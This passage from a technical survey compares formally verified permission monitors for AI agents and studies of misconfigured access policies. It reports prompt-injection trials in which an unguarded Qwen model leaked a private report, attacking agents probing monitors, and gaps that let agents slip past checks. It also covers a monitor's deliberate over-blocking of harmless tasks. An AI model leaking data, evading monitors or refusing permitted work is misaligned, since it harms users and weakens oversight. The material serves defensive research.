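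The researchers tried these checks on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, 24 of which were the possible orderings of a single four-permission policy. An independent program explored every allowed sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all workflows and 30 lost at least one. The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. The result for the 21 is more informative, because the proof already rules out certifying a revision that loses a workflow, but the checks can fail to certify a harmless one. In another test, they failed to certify a harmless reordering of overlapping licence pools.

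The team also studied a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its free quota from five messages to ten. The checks certified the change, but only for successful messages within one quota period, because Agenra's model doesn't include Dyad's refunds for failed messages or its quota resets.

### Preserving workflows is not the same as safety

A certificate means that the new policy allows everything the old one did, but it doesn't limit what else the new policy allows. In the deletion example, adding a second permission for A at the end of the original list preserves every workflow but also lets the agent delete A twice.

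Shivakumar and colleagues show the same problem in an application that emails the public parts of a private report to one recipient. Raising the quota for address lookups lets the agent check the address again, which is harmless. Raising the quota for sending lets it send a second email if a reviewer approves that one too. Both edits preserve every workflow, so both receive certificates. Raising the payment agent's quota for approving a certain payment from one to two would also receive a certificate, although the agent might then pay twice.

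Agenra checks safety separately by searching every sequence of events up to a chosen length, using the same Lean functions that check real calls. A proof shows that the search misses nothing within that length, provided the researchers' model includes every result the tools could return. For the report application, the search visited 66,575 states in less than a second for six events, and 12.3 million states in 154 seconds for eight. An agent's task can easily run longer than that, and the search doesn't guarantee safety beyond the chosen length.

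Live trials suggest that the rules work but don't show a benefit from the proofs. In 20 runs with planted instructions, an unguarded Qwen model sent the private report 15 times. Agenra reduced this to zero, and so did a hand-written guard. The attacks still disrupted the work, since Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks whether it had Agenra, the hand-written guard or no guard. Agenra's advantage is in maintenance, because its quotas are declarations that a program can analyse after each edit.

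### Changing the rules while the monitor runs

Agenra's certificates apply to tasks that start under the new policy. If the owner changes the rules during a task, the monitor also needs a history that the new rules can use. AgentCore avoids this problem by ending the session, which also resets the agent's limits.

*Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) studies when a running monitor can switch to a new rule using only what it has stored. In their example, the law requires an authority to notify people within 30 days, and the deadline drops to 15. The monitor already tracks how long each notification has been outstanding, so it can switch. A monitor whose old rule allowed everything has stored nothing, so it can't switch to a rule about the past. Likewise, a payment monitor that deletes records of drafts after 24 hours could switch to a one-hour rule, but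 not to a 48-hour rule.

An algorithm can decide whether a given switch will always work. The problem is PSPACE-complete for rules about order alone. Time limits make it harder, and if time is continuous, the worst-case computation grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The logic also has no variables, so it can't express a rule about "this payment", whichever payment that is. The result still shows why an owner should check, before changing a temporal rule during a task, whether the monitor has kept the facts that the new rule needs.

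### Labels that follow data through a program

Agenra and LeanGuard are designed for structured tool calls with known effects. An agent that can run shell commands is harder to control, because one command may start a program that reads files, combines them and sends the result over the network. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such agents. The monitor attaches a sensitivity label to every file and updates the labels after each action.

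In their example, a file of server details is Sensitive, a status report is Public, and the policy forbids uploading anything above Public:

```
action                                    label of the report   decision
1  upload the report                      Public                allow
2  copy the server file over the report   becomes Sensitive     allow
3  upload the report                      Sensitive             deny
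```

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command would have to treat them alike. Tether distinguishes them because the copy carried the Sensitive label. The label stays with the data even if the agent passes the data through ten temporary files. Dogwood searches a log of events and has no such labels, so its rules would need a separate pattern for each number of intermediate files. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the server details, but it would also block harmless uploads.

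Tether reduces everything an agent does to 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying, uploading and gaining administrator privileges. Its state consists of the files' labels, the agent's privilege level and a label for the agent's context. The context label rises when the agent reads something sensitive. The policy language is part of Lean, so the monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about.

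Four proofs apply to every policy in the language:

- Adding rules can't override a rule that denies an action.
- No other rule can bypass a policy that the author has marked as required.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A refused action leaves the labels and privileges unchanged.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy used in their tests, which hold for sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so a mistake by the model could not produce a false theorem.

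Another of the seven invariants is that the agent can never gain administrator privileges once it has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data. This role change is impossible because the policy refuses the privileges while the context label is above a certain level, and no action lowers that label. The payment agent could have a similar rule that stops it from taking the Approver role after reading an invoice from an unknown sender. Tether would need new code for this, since it has only two privilege levels, ordinary user and administrator.

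### Finding out what a command did

These proofs are about abstract actions, so they protect a real computer only if Tether correctly infers which actions a command performs. Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system). A local proxy holds outgoing network traffic. If the policy allows all the inferred actions, Tether applies the file changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

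System calls show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether the written data came from the first file. Tether assumes it did, which avoids missing a leak but causes false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then blocks later actions even if the agent never uses the files' contents.

The inference has no proof, so the researchers tested it. A fuzzer generated chains of file operations, carried them out through randomly chosen commands and system calls, and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the expected ones. An attacking agent also tried to steal or alter protected files. These tests exposed gaps, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file several names. Over three versions of Tether, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero. This is good evidence that Tether blocks the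 tested routes, but a determined attacker may find others.

In the main test, Tether replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. It blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). For comparison, Auto Mode in Claude Code, which uses a language model to judge each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

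Two choices favour Tether in these figures. The main test includes only runs whose actions Tether can trace and model. This excludes runs with background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block those actions outright. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on benchmark runs, so the false-alarm rate could be higher elsewhere. Tether cannot catch some attacks, such as putting malicious code into a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues judged that a monitor would have to understand the content in 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other.

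### A solver that examines the steps of a task

Tether's owner has to write a policy and label the files, whereas FAVA starts from plain-language instructions like those Zhang and colleagues surveyed. Their survey excluded stubs, inactive projects and those with faked popularity ratings, and 90% of the projects in it had rules about order. Some instruction files also had nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface. A fixed list of permitted tools can't express such rules.

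FAVA first uses a language model to extract the intent, protected data, actions, preconditions and destinations. An ordinary program turns this record into a permission graph. Each node is a data source, a tool call or a destination, and the edges show data flows and dependencies between steps. During the task, FAVA adds a node for each new event and calls the solver before any action that could have an effect.

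The encoding uses two kinds of unknown, plus facts about what has already happened:

```
H[v, secret]            step v carries secret data
A[v, send]              step v has permission to send
Seen(tests_passed, v)   the tests passed before step v

A[v, commit]  implies  Seen(tests_passed, v)
not (H[v, secret] and A[v, send])
```

Labels spread along the edges. Suppose an agent reads a secret file, summarises it and tries to post the summary online. The posting step inherits the label `secret` and also needs permission to send. The last rule forbids that combination, so the formula is unsatisfiable and FAVA blocks the post. A summary counts as safe only if the policy lists the summarising tool as a trusted way to remove secrets.

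Zhang and colleagues argue that the solver's decision is sound for a given graph. They also show that discovering more sensitive data can never turn a refusal into permission. Only an explicit event can do that, such as a passed test that satisfies a precondition. Neither result covers the language model's reading of the instructions, and the solver cannot enforce a rule that the model overlooks.

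Across 801 test cases, FAVA made the right decision in 90.5%. The table compares its results with what a program would score by blocking everything, calculated from the numbers of harmful and harmless cases:

| Test set | Cases | FAVA correct | Harmless cases FAVA allowed | Score for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 217 | 90.8% | 1 of 16 | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 359 | 84.4% | 2 of 56 | 84.4% |
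| ActPlane, public cases | 35 | 100% | 15 of 15 | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 190 | 100% | 76 of 76 | 60.0% |
| All | 801 | 90.5% | 94 of 163 | 79.7% |

On OpenAgentSafety, a keyword filter blocked every case and scored 84.4%, the same as FAVA. FAVA is no better than a blanket refusal on the two largest sets, which together make up 72% of the cases. Its perfect score on the recorded traces doesn't show that it can find violations unaided, because FAVA attaches evidence supplied by the benchmark to the violating steps.

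Much of the over-blocking is deliberate. Even when the solver finds no violation, FAVA refuses the action if the record extracted by the language model marks the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. Other refusals come from misreading. In one case, the agent had to write an apology that quoted an insult, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse.

FAVA missed only 7 of 638 harmful cases, which might justify the refusals where a mistake would do serious harm. The solver adds a median delay of under a millisecond per check, but reading the instructions and building the first graph took 18.9 seconds on average.

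### What the proofs take for granted

All four monitors assume that every relevant action passes through them. Their other assumptions differ:

| Monitor | What the proof or solver covers | Main parts of the trusted base | Overlapping actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Agreement between rules and decisions | Program that reads the application's data; hand-reviewed rules | Logs each call before it runs |
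| Agenra | Use of permissions, origin of arguments, preserved workflows | Python translation, tool declarations, labels | Lock allows one call at a time |
| Tether | Invariants over abstract actions | System-call tracing, inference of actions, starting labels | Policy can block background processes |
| FAVA | Decision on a given graph | Language model's extraction, policy translation, list of trusted transformations | Not modelled |

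Translation is a weak point in Agenra and FAVA. In Agenra, a Python program converts the policy for the Lean core and passes the approved call to the tool. If the program passed on a different amount from the one Lean checked, it would not violate any theorem. FAVA's translation is riskier because it begins with a language model interpreting ambiguous text. Tether runs the policy directly in Lean, so it needs no policy translator, but it has to translate system calls into actions.

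Tool declarations can be wrong too. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor let it make an undeclared deletion. Tether would be more likely to catch this on the local machine because it observes the effects. It can't observe what a remote bank does after receiving a request, so payments still need a declaration.

Labels depend on human judgement in every system that uses them. Agenra marks the cleaned-up report as Public because the application's owner vouches for the cleaning tool. If the tool leaves a confidential paragraph in the report, that paragraph is released even though the proof still holds.

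Agenra's proofs assume that one call finishes before the next begins. Its lock enforces this within one running copy of the monitor, so the monitor would process two approvals in the same message one after the other. The lock doesn't prevent someone from changing the payment record through another program, so the payment service would still need to check the record at commit time. FAVA doesn't model concurrent calls or changes that occur between a check and the action it allows.

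### Invariant (C) under each monitor

None of the four papers tests a rule against approving one's own payments, but their languages show how each monitor might handle it.

LeanGuard could express the invariant almost directly, with a rule that refuses approval if the log contains an earlier draft of the same payment by the same principal. If the drafting tool assigns the payment number, the log lacks that number until the tool finishes, so the owner could add a rule, like one in the DTap policy, that refuses new calls while an earlier call is unresolved. The proof would then guarantee that the monitor applies both rules correctly to the log.

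In Agenra, a history rule could refuse an approval if the payment number came from a drafting call in the same task. But the agent might look up the same number in a list of open payments, and then the drafting call would not be among the steps that produced it. An origin rule is safer. It could require every approved payment number to come from a tool that lists only payments drafted by others. The Lean proof would cover where the number came from, but not whether the tool leaves out the agent's own drafts. The tool would probably read the `drafted_by` attribute to exclude them, so the owner would still need that record.

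FAVA could label each payment that the agent drafts and forbid approval of anything with that label. This has the same gap as Agenra's history rule, because a number from a list might arrive without the label. FAVA might still refuse the approval if the language model marked payments as sensitive, but it would then also refuse approvals of colleagues' drafts.

Tether is the least suited to this invariant because it has no action for approving a payment. If payments were files, the owner could try to label every file that the agent writes. However, when a command reads one file and writes another, Tether gives the new file the old one's label, so the agent could fill in a payment template with one command and the draft would carry the template's label. Tether would be more useful alongside a payment monitor, because one of Tether's proved invariants restricts network access to a list of approved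 hosts. If the bank is not on that list, a program written by the agent can't bypass the payment monitor by contacting the bank directly.

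## What do studies of misconfigured permissions show?

A proof about permissions is worth the effort only if it rules out mistakes that people make. Researchers have looked for those mistakes by interviewing administrators, watching them repair faulty settings, and measuring the policies they write. Since 2025, researchers have also measured the tools that AI agents use.

### Administrators who don't hear about changes

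For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 administrators at five organisations. Eight of the 11 interviews covered doors and keys, and three covered file systems. No for-profit company or very large organisation took part. The interviews are therefore good evidence of which kinds of mistakes occur, but not of how often they occur.

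The people who decide who should have access are usually not the administrators who enter those decisions into the system. Administrators don't know when the settings should change, and the people making the decisions can't see the settings. Six of the administrators recalled staff changes that nobody had reported to them. One sends the responsible managers a monthly list of who has access to what, but two of the recipients said they check such lists only once or twice a year and occasionally find somebody who shouldn't be on them.

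Stored records were often wrong too. One administrator let the recorded owner of a folder decide who could read it, and sometimes learned that the owner had left the university. Another department noted on index cards which keys each person had, but didn't update the cards when somebody changed a lock. A solver can't detect either problem, because the error is in the data rather than the rule. The payment agent would have the same problem if its `acts_for` attribute named an analyst who had left the company.

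Bauer and colleagues also describe a role change at the bank Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. An employee had moved from a compliance job, where he monitored trades, to a job where he made them. The bank didn't remove his old access rights, and he used them to trade far beyond the bank's limits. This violates an invariant like (B), which forbids holding two conflicting roles at once. He also used what he had learned in compliance, which he would have kept even if the bank had revoked his old rights. An agent that drops a role likewise keeps whatever it has read, unless somebody clears its context.

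Sometimes the system can't express the rule that people want. In *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) compared the access rules a group of office workers ideally wanted with the ones they put in place. With a more flexible system, people wrote rules that were less permissive and fitted their needs better. Restricting a policy language so that a solver can analyse it may therefore make policies more permissive, if people replace the rule they can't write with a broader one.

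### Fixes that grant too much

The complaints that expose missing permissions under default denial also put pressure on administrators to grant too much, and few people complain about that.

In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) found that administrators often handle denied requests by trial and error, loosening settings until the request goes through. They blamed this largely on error messages that explain too little. Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Multiview* that 38.1% of the cases in that study ended with a new security problem.

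*From Paranoia to Compliance*, by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, describes a study of 486 real cases, some from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Its own analysis of 316 Stack Exchange posts about making systems more secure found access control among the most difficult subjects. A study of more than 251,000 Stack Overflow posts, summarised by the Internet Society, attributes trouble with cloud settings to technical errors, poor usability and a lack of support. People tend to post the problems they couldn't solve, so forum samples probably overstate how often administrators make mistakes.

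In a controlled experiment, Shen and colleagues gave 20 people, 11 professionals and 9 graduate students, five access-denied problems to fix on a virtual machine. For each problem, ten people received a report from Multiview, the researchers' tool, and ten did not. A security expert judged 22 of the 50 fixes made without the report to be insecure (44%), compared with one of the 50 made with it (2%). People with the report also finished in 62% less time on average.

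In the hardest problem, a student volunteer can't open this year's applications to a graduate school. Seven of the ten people without the report fixed this insecurely. A common mistake was to add the student to the admissions officers' group, whose members can also read financial records. One person who had the report made the same mistake after ignoring its list of consequences. On the easiest problem, nobody in either group made an insecure change.

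Multiview tries changes that would let a blocked request through, keeps the ones that grant the least, and replays other requests to find out what else each change would allow. It skips requests that the change can't affect. On a real university website, this reduced 5.05 billion possible requests to 18,348, which took 29 seconds to replay. The experiment suggests that people choose better fixes when they can see the consequences. Multiview uses no solver, so the experiment doesn't show that a proof would help more than a replay.

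### Permissions that programs never use

Policies can also be too broad from the start. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured this in 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, on demand. Their tool, PrivLess, reads an application's source code, works out which permissions its calls to AWS need, and compares them with those its developers granted.

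Of the 789 applications, 376 (47.7%) had more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Wildcards make the average much higher. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions had 2,878 permissions on average, and the rest had about 15. The paper gives two averages for all the applications, 419 and 683, so the median is the safer figure.

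Nearly 89% of the applications in the sample used a single policy for all their functions. In one, which manages a list of tasks, five functions share a policy with six permissions, although each function needs only one, so the function that displays tasks can also delete them. An agent that keeps one broad role throughout a task has much the same weakness, and changing roles between phases is comparable to giving each function its own policy. Separate policies help, but an estimated 41% of the permissions in them were still unnecessary.

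PrivLess can miss calls that go through third-party libraries, making a necessary permission look unused. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried the reduced policies on five applications. They couldn't deploy one of them, and they found that the reduction broke one function. The sample also includes only open-source projects that keep their permissions in one kind of configuration file.

The method doesn't carry over easily to agents, because a language model chooses its calls while it works, whereas an ordinary function's source code determines which calls it can make. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, presents an AWS method that instead uses request logs to make a policy more restrictive. Yeboah-Duako and Datta object that methods based on logs miss whatever a program hasn't yet done. For an agent, that could include a legitimate action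 it needs only once a year.

### Counting the requests a policy allows

A solver's comparison of two policies doesn't measure how much more the new one allows. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, present Quacky, a tool that counts the additional requests. It translates policies into formulas, much as Zelkova does, and passes them to a model counter, a program that computes how many solutions a formula has:

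```
count( Allowed_new and not Allowed_old )
```

Text can have any length, so the user has to set a maximum length to keep the count finite. Suppose there are 40 approved suppliers and an edit raises the payment agent's limit from $5,000 to $6,000. Counting only whole-dollar amounts, the edit adds 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 combinations of amount and supplier.

Their main example is a real mistake. In December 2021, AWS extended the policy that its automated support systems use and accidentally included the action GetObject, which reads the contents of customers' files. A bot that tracks such policies published the change, several people raised concerns, and AWS removed the action. Quacky gives these counts for simplified versions of the policy, with resource names of up to 100 characters:

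| Version | Actions allowed | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10^138 |
| With GetObject | 47 | 2.22 × 10^205 |
| After the correction | 46 | 1.78 × 10^205 |

In Eiers and colleagues' figures, GetObject increases the count by about 25%, although they describe the increase as almost an order of magnitude. GetObject still has an unusually wide reach, since the count stayed at 2.22 × 10^205 when they removed a different action instead.

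The number of requests a policy allows is a poor measure of danger, however. The corrected policy allows about 10^66 times as many requests as the original, but most of them concern files that don't exist, unless the user supplies a list of real ones. The count also doesn't reflect what a request could do. Adding one fraudulent supplier to the payment agent's rule under the old limit would raise the count by only 5,000, far less than harmlessly raising the limit to $6,000 would.

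Eiers and colleagues tested Quacky on 41 policies from AWS help forums. They also made 546 variants from 29 of those policies, for example by deleting a condition or replacing a list of actions with a wildcard. Quacky found 308 variants more permissive than the original, 50 less permissive, 156 equivalent and 32 incomparable. The variants were made to test the tool, so they can't show which mistakes people make most often. Eiers and colleagues also warn that the forum sample is small and may not be representative.

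Counting solutions needs a specialised program because an ordinary solver finds them one at a time. On one small policy, Z3 found only 3,125 solutions within its 20-minute limit, while Quacky counted all 2.2 trillion in under a second. For one part of its public-access check, Zelkova counts the internet addresses a policy admits and treats the policy as public if there are more than a set number, as D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues explain in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024).

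### Agents and their tools

Most measurements of agents' permissions concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examines 2,562 servers, of which 1,438 use network functions and 1,237 use system resources. Many tools need such access, so these figures don't show how many servers have more access than they need.

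Servers often offer more tools than a task requires. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server has over 90 tools, some of which delete files or logs, and most programs that run agents provide no easy way to select a safe subset. Almost all of these programs also enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. An agent that may use everything a server offers can therefore gain the power to delete a repository without an administrator changing its permissions. A policy that lists each permitted tool would block new tools by default.

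A tool can also do more than its description suggests. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21,097 servers and classified 4,806, of which 787 (16.4%) could access files although their category didn't suggest it. They call this a coarse signal because a tool for storing an agent's memories, for instance, may have good reason to save a file. Further tests confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. Servers that run on the user's own computer typically have all the user's file permissions, so approving one harmless-looking call doesn't restrict what the server does. A sandbox with narrower file access contained the problem in all 150 cases and still let the tools do their normal work.

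Such a sandbox needs a list of what each server may do. *AgentBound* (2025) compares automatically generated lists with ones that people wrote for 48 servers. Each list covers 17 capabilities, and the two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96%), but they matched completely for only 28 of the 48 servers (58%).

People don't necessarily write good rules for their own agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) assigned 113 people without a software background to one of three systems. The first asked them to approve every action, and the second had a language model review actions. The third had them set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Everyone then supervised a simulated agent through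 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

Standing rules protected people least. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

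The design of the experiment explains part of this. The categories for spending, sending and deleting each contained both requested and unwanted actions, so "never" would have blocked necessary work and "allow" would have let the unwanted actions through. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the rules couldn't distinguish requested actions from unwanted ones. The payment agent's original policy had the same defect. It couldn't enforce invariant (C) until the system recorded who had drafted each payment.

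### Which check would catch each mistake

The table matches these mistakes with the kinds of analysis described so far. None of the studies classifies errors this way, so the matches are inferences from the published descriptions. The first row refers to the Capital One breach, in which an attacker gained control of a role with broad access to the bank's cloud storage. The actual policy is confidential, but Eiers and colleagues model it as a rule that lets the role list and read every storage area.

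| Mistake | Check that would catch it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A role can read all of a bank's cloud storage | Single-policy check | A statement of what the role should read |
| A support policy gains the right to read customers' files | Comparison of versions | A reviewer who examines the new permissions |
| A server adds a deletion tool | Comparison of versions | The earlier list of tools |
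| A volunteer joins the admissions officers' group | Comparison of access before and after | Stored group memberships, not only the rules |
| A function has permissions it never uses | Comparison with a minimal policy | A list of the permissions it needs |
| A trader keeps his compliance rights | Reachability search | Written rules for granting and removing roles |
| Nobody reports that an employee has left | None | Correct staff records |
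| A tool opens files outside its stated purpose | None | A sandbox, or a test of the tool |
| A user approves an unwanted action | None | Better judgement by the user |

Comparing two policies can catch more of these mistakes than any other check, but catching several of them requires more than the policies' text. For example, adding the volunteer to a group changes no rules, so a tool that compares only the rules would report no difference.

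The argument for reachability searches has the least empirical support. Only the trader's case calls for one, and a search would have helped only if the bank had described its transfers as rules. None of the measurements of agents covered harmful sequences of role changes. The lack of evidence may mean that such sequences are rare, or only that nobody has counted them.

A wrong network setup can also make a correct proof irrelevant. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills under a rule that lets the agent attack any machine it can reach, because the company assumes the agent can reach only test machines. If somebody connects the test network to the internet by mistake, the rule also permits attacks on real systems. The rule could still pass every check in the table, so somebody has to test the assumption on the network itself.

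### Evidence that verification prevents incidents

No controlled study appears to have tested whether organisations that verify their policies have fewer incidents. The Multiview experiment comes closest and found a large effect, but it measured insecure fixes in an exercise with 20 people and relied on one expert's judgement. Yan's experiment was also controlled, but it tested rules that people wrote without any analysis. Zelkova is heavily used, but that doesn't show that breaches have become rarer.

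There is better evidence that misconfiguration does harm. Busch and colleagues cite a study by Dietrich and others in which a third of system operators had experienced a security incident related to misconfiguration. Some of the larger figures are less reliable. Yeboah-Duako and Datta repeat an estimate of more than $5 trillion in losses, which comes from DivvyCloud, a company that sold cloud security software.

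Even reliable figures of this kind wouldn't show how many incidents a solver could have prevented. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of 49 attacks by insiders, in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorised access at the time. A solver that checks an organisation's rules may not catch an account someone forgot to close, because the rules themselves may be exactly as intended.

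Comparing the old and new versions of the AWS support policy would have detected the added permission before release. The mistake reached customers three years after Amazon had described Zelkova, and Eiers and colleagues don't say whether anybody ran a comparison. If somebody did, they would have expected the result "more permissive", because the edit was meant to add permissions. Checking the invariant that the support role never reads the contents of customers' files would have singled out GetObject, but only if somebody had already written that invariant down.

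## Who writes the rules, and what if the proved statement is the wrong one?

A solver proves only the formula it receives, which may not match what the owner meant, so the payment agent can pass every proof and still be unsafe. The invariant may be too weak, the policy may satisfy it only because it allows nothing, or an attribute may not mean what whoever wrote the rule assumed.

### An invariant that is too weak

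Suppose the owner wants a person to approve large expenses, and asks for a proof that no agent ever approves a payment above $5,000. The condition `amount <= 5000` in the approval rule makes the proof easy. A supplier then sends an invoice for $12,000, one agent splits it into three payments of $4,000, and another agent approves all three.

```
proved:     each approved payment is at most $5,000
intended:   approved payments for one invoice total at most $5,000
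```

The intended invariant needs a running total for each invoice, which the policy doesn't have. Weak invariants are tempting partly because they need only data the policy already has.

Invariant (C), that no agent approves a payment it drafted, also does not guarantee the independent judgement it is meant to give the owner. (C) still holds if a second agent approves every payment it receives.

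### A rule that allows nothing

A policy that lets no agent do anything satisfies every invariant of the form "no agent ever does this". Logicians say the invariant then holds vacuously.

Imagine that the company's handbook says "Preparers and approvers may cancel payments", and somebody turns the sentence into a rule too literally:

```
permit cancel  when the principal holds Preparer and holds Approver
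```

The owner wants to prove that no agent cancels a payment the bank has already sent. The solver first returns a counterexample in which an agent with both roles cancels a sent payment. The analyst knows from the reachability search that no agent can hold both roles, so she adds invariant (B) as an assumption. The query becomes unsatisfiable and the proof succeeds, but only because no agent can cancel any payment, sent or unsent.

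A second query exposes the mistake by leaving out the condition about sent payments:

```
Allowed  and  action = cancel  and  not (preparer and approver)
```

If no values satisfy this, nobody can ever use the permission. Checking the rule alone for impossible conditions would miss the problem, because the rule is consistent by itself and the contradiction comes from the rules for taking roles.

Under default denial, a user who can't work usually complains, but an agent may not. When an agent asks AgentCore's gateway for a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current policies would always deny. AWS presents this as a safeguard, since an agent can't try a tool it doesn't know about. This filtering could also hide the faulty cancellation rule, because an agent that never sees the tool won't call it, and the log will show no refusal.

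### Attributes that mean something else

The condition `amount <= 5000` doesn't specify a unit. If the author means dollars but the payment tool uses cents, the limit is $50 and legitimate payments fail. If the author writes the limit in cents, as 500,000, and the tool uses dollars, the agent can approve a payment of $500,000. A solver can prove that the policy enforces either number. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the same warning about a bank's refund limit, which must use the units the refund tool declares.

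A policy author can also be wrong about where a value comes from. AWS distinguishes facts in the caller's identity token, which the language model can't alter, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes itself. Suppose payment 1042 is for $50,000, and the approval tool takes a payment number and an amount. If the agent passes 1042 and $3,200, a rule that tests the amount argument allows the call. That is safe if the tool pays the amount in the call, but not if it looks up payment 1042 and pays the recorded $50,000, because the rule checked only the amount the agent wrote.

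Spelling causes similar errors. Frank Dickson, the analyst who commented on Greenlight, points out in CBINEWS that a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. A variant spelling of a supplier's name leads to a refusal if the rule uses a list of approved suppliers, but lets the payment through if it uses a list of blocked ones.

### How AgentCore drafts a policy

Language models now write many of these rules. AgentCore's policy feature, generally available since March 2026, lets teams describe a rule in ordinary language and converts it to Cedar (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The model's draft goes through the same schema validation and solver checks as a policy written by hand. Any error they find guides the model's next attempt.

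AWS says that this loop significantly improves the accuracy of the drafts, but gives no figure. What it can detect follows from the checks it runs. Applied to drafts for the payment agent, they would give these results:

| Error in the drafted rule | Detected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misspells `amount` | Yes | The schema has no such attribute |
| Requires a currency to be both dollars and euros | Yes | No request can satisfy the rule |
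| Permits payments of at least $100 or less than $100 | Yes | The rule allows every amount |
| Sets the limit at $50,000 instead of $5,000 | No | Both are valid limits |
| Requires both roles for cancelling | No | The rule alone contains no contradiction |
| Leaves out the sentence about an agent's own drafts | No | The remaining rules are valid |

To catch the undetected errors, somebody has to compare the draft with the original request or state an invariant separately.

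AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* describes the drafts as options for a person to review, which the service deletes after seven days unless somebody creates a policy from them. A trial in log-only mode could then expose the $50,000 limit, but only if a payment between $5,000 and $50,000 arrives during the trial.

### Translating rules about earlier actions

AgentCore can also draft temporal rules in Dogwood, which creates more ways to mistranslate a sentence. The system splits a document into single rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, and translates the rest. It then compiles each translation with Dogwood's compiler. If the compiler rejects a translation, the model uses the error messages to revise it, up to a fixed number of times.

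AWS's example is the rulebook of a retail bank. One rule blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but it's unclear whether failed attempts count. The model's version includes them, which is the cautious reading but still a guess. Similarly, "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account, and both versions would compile.

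Setting aside rules that can't be translated prevents some silent errors, because a model forced to translate one could write a policy that compiles but enforces something else. For example, the bank might want agents to use sound professional judgement, which is not a condition on any tool call. It might also want to block wire transfers at weekends, but Dogwood can't look up the day of the week.

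Another of the bank's sentences forbids a transfer unless somebody has verified the caller's identity for that account within the last 15 minutes. The translation is a permit rule:

```
AWS's translation:   permit transfer  when verified within 15 minutes
alternative:         forbid transfer  unless verified within 15 minutes
```

In AWS's example, where no other rule permits transfers, both versions block transfers by unverified callers. The second also needs a separate permit rule before verified callers can transfer anything. If the bank later adds a rule permitting any transfer up to $1,000, the first version lets an unverified caller move $1,000, while the second still blocks the transfer. The original sentence is a prohibition, so the second version is the safer translation.

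A faithful translation can also preserve a gap in the original policy. The bank requires a supervisor's approval, recorded within the last 30 minutes, for each charge on which the agent refunds more than $500. It caps each refund at $2,500 and allows three attempts per account in an hour. These rules allow the agent to refund the same $2,500 charge three times on one approval, for a total of $7,500. The refund tool might reject duplicates, but the policy doesn't require it to.

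AWS shows each rule next to the sentence it came from, and advises the owner to compare them because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". This comparison could expose the guess about failed transfers, but is less likely to expose the triple refund, because in that case the sentence and the rule agree.

### What Greenlight adds

AWS Greenlight, still in preview in December 2026, drafts rules from a much wider range of material. Teams can give it business data, security standards and operating manuals as well as procedures and logs of tool calls, according to Pogorelec. A developer starts the process by typing "govern my agent" into a coding assistant.

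Greenlight's solver looks for contradictions within a rule. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that it also looks for gaps and for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. For example, permission to read invoices and permission to send email may each be harmless, but together they let an agent leak the invoices. Support for multi-agent systems is still planned.

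Before a team accepts a change, Greenlight shows which scenarios and recorded calls the new rules would block, so reviewers can judge concrete cases instead of formulas. After deployment, it can propose further changes based on recent activity, which a person has to approve.

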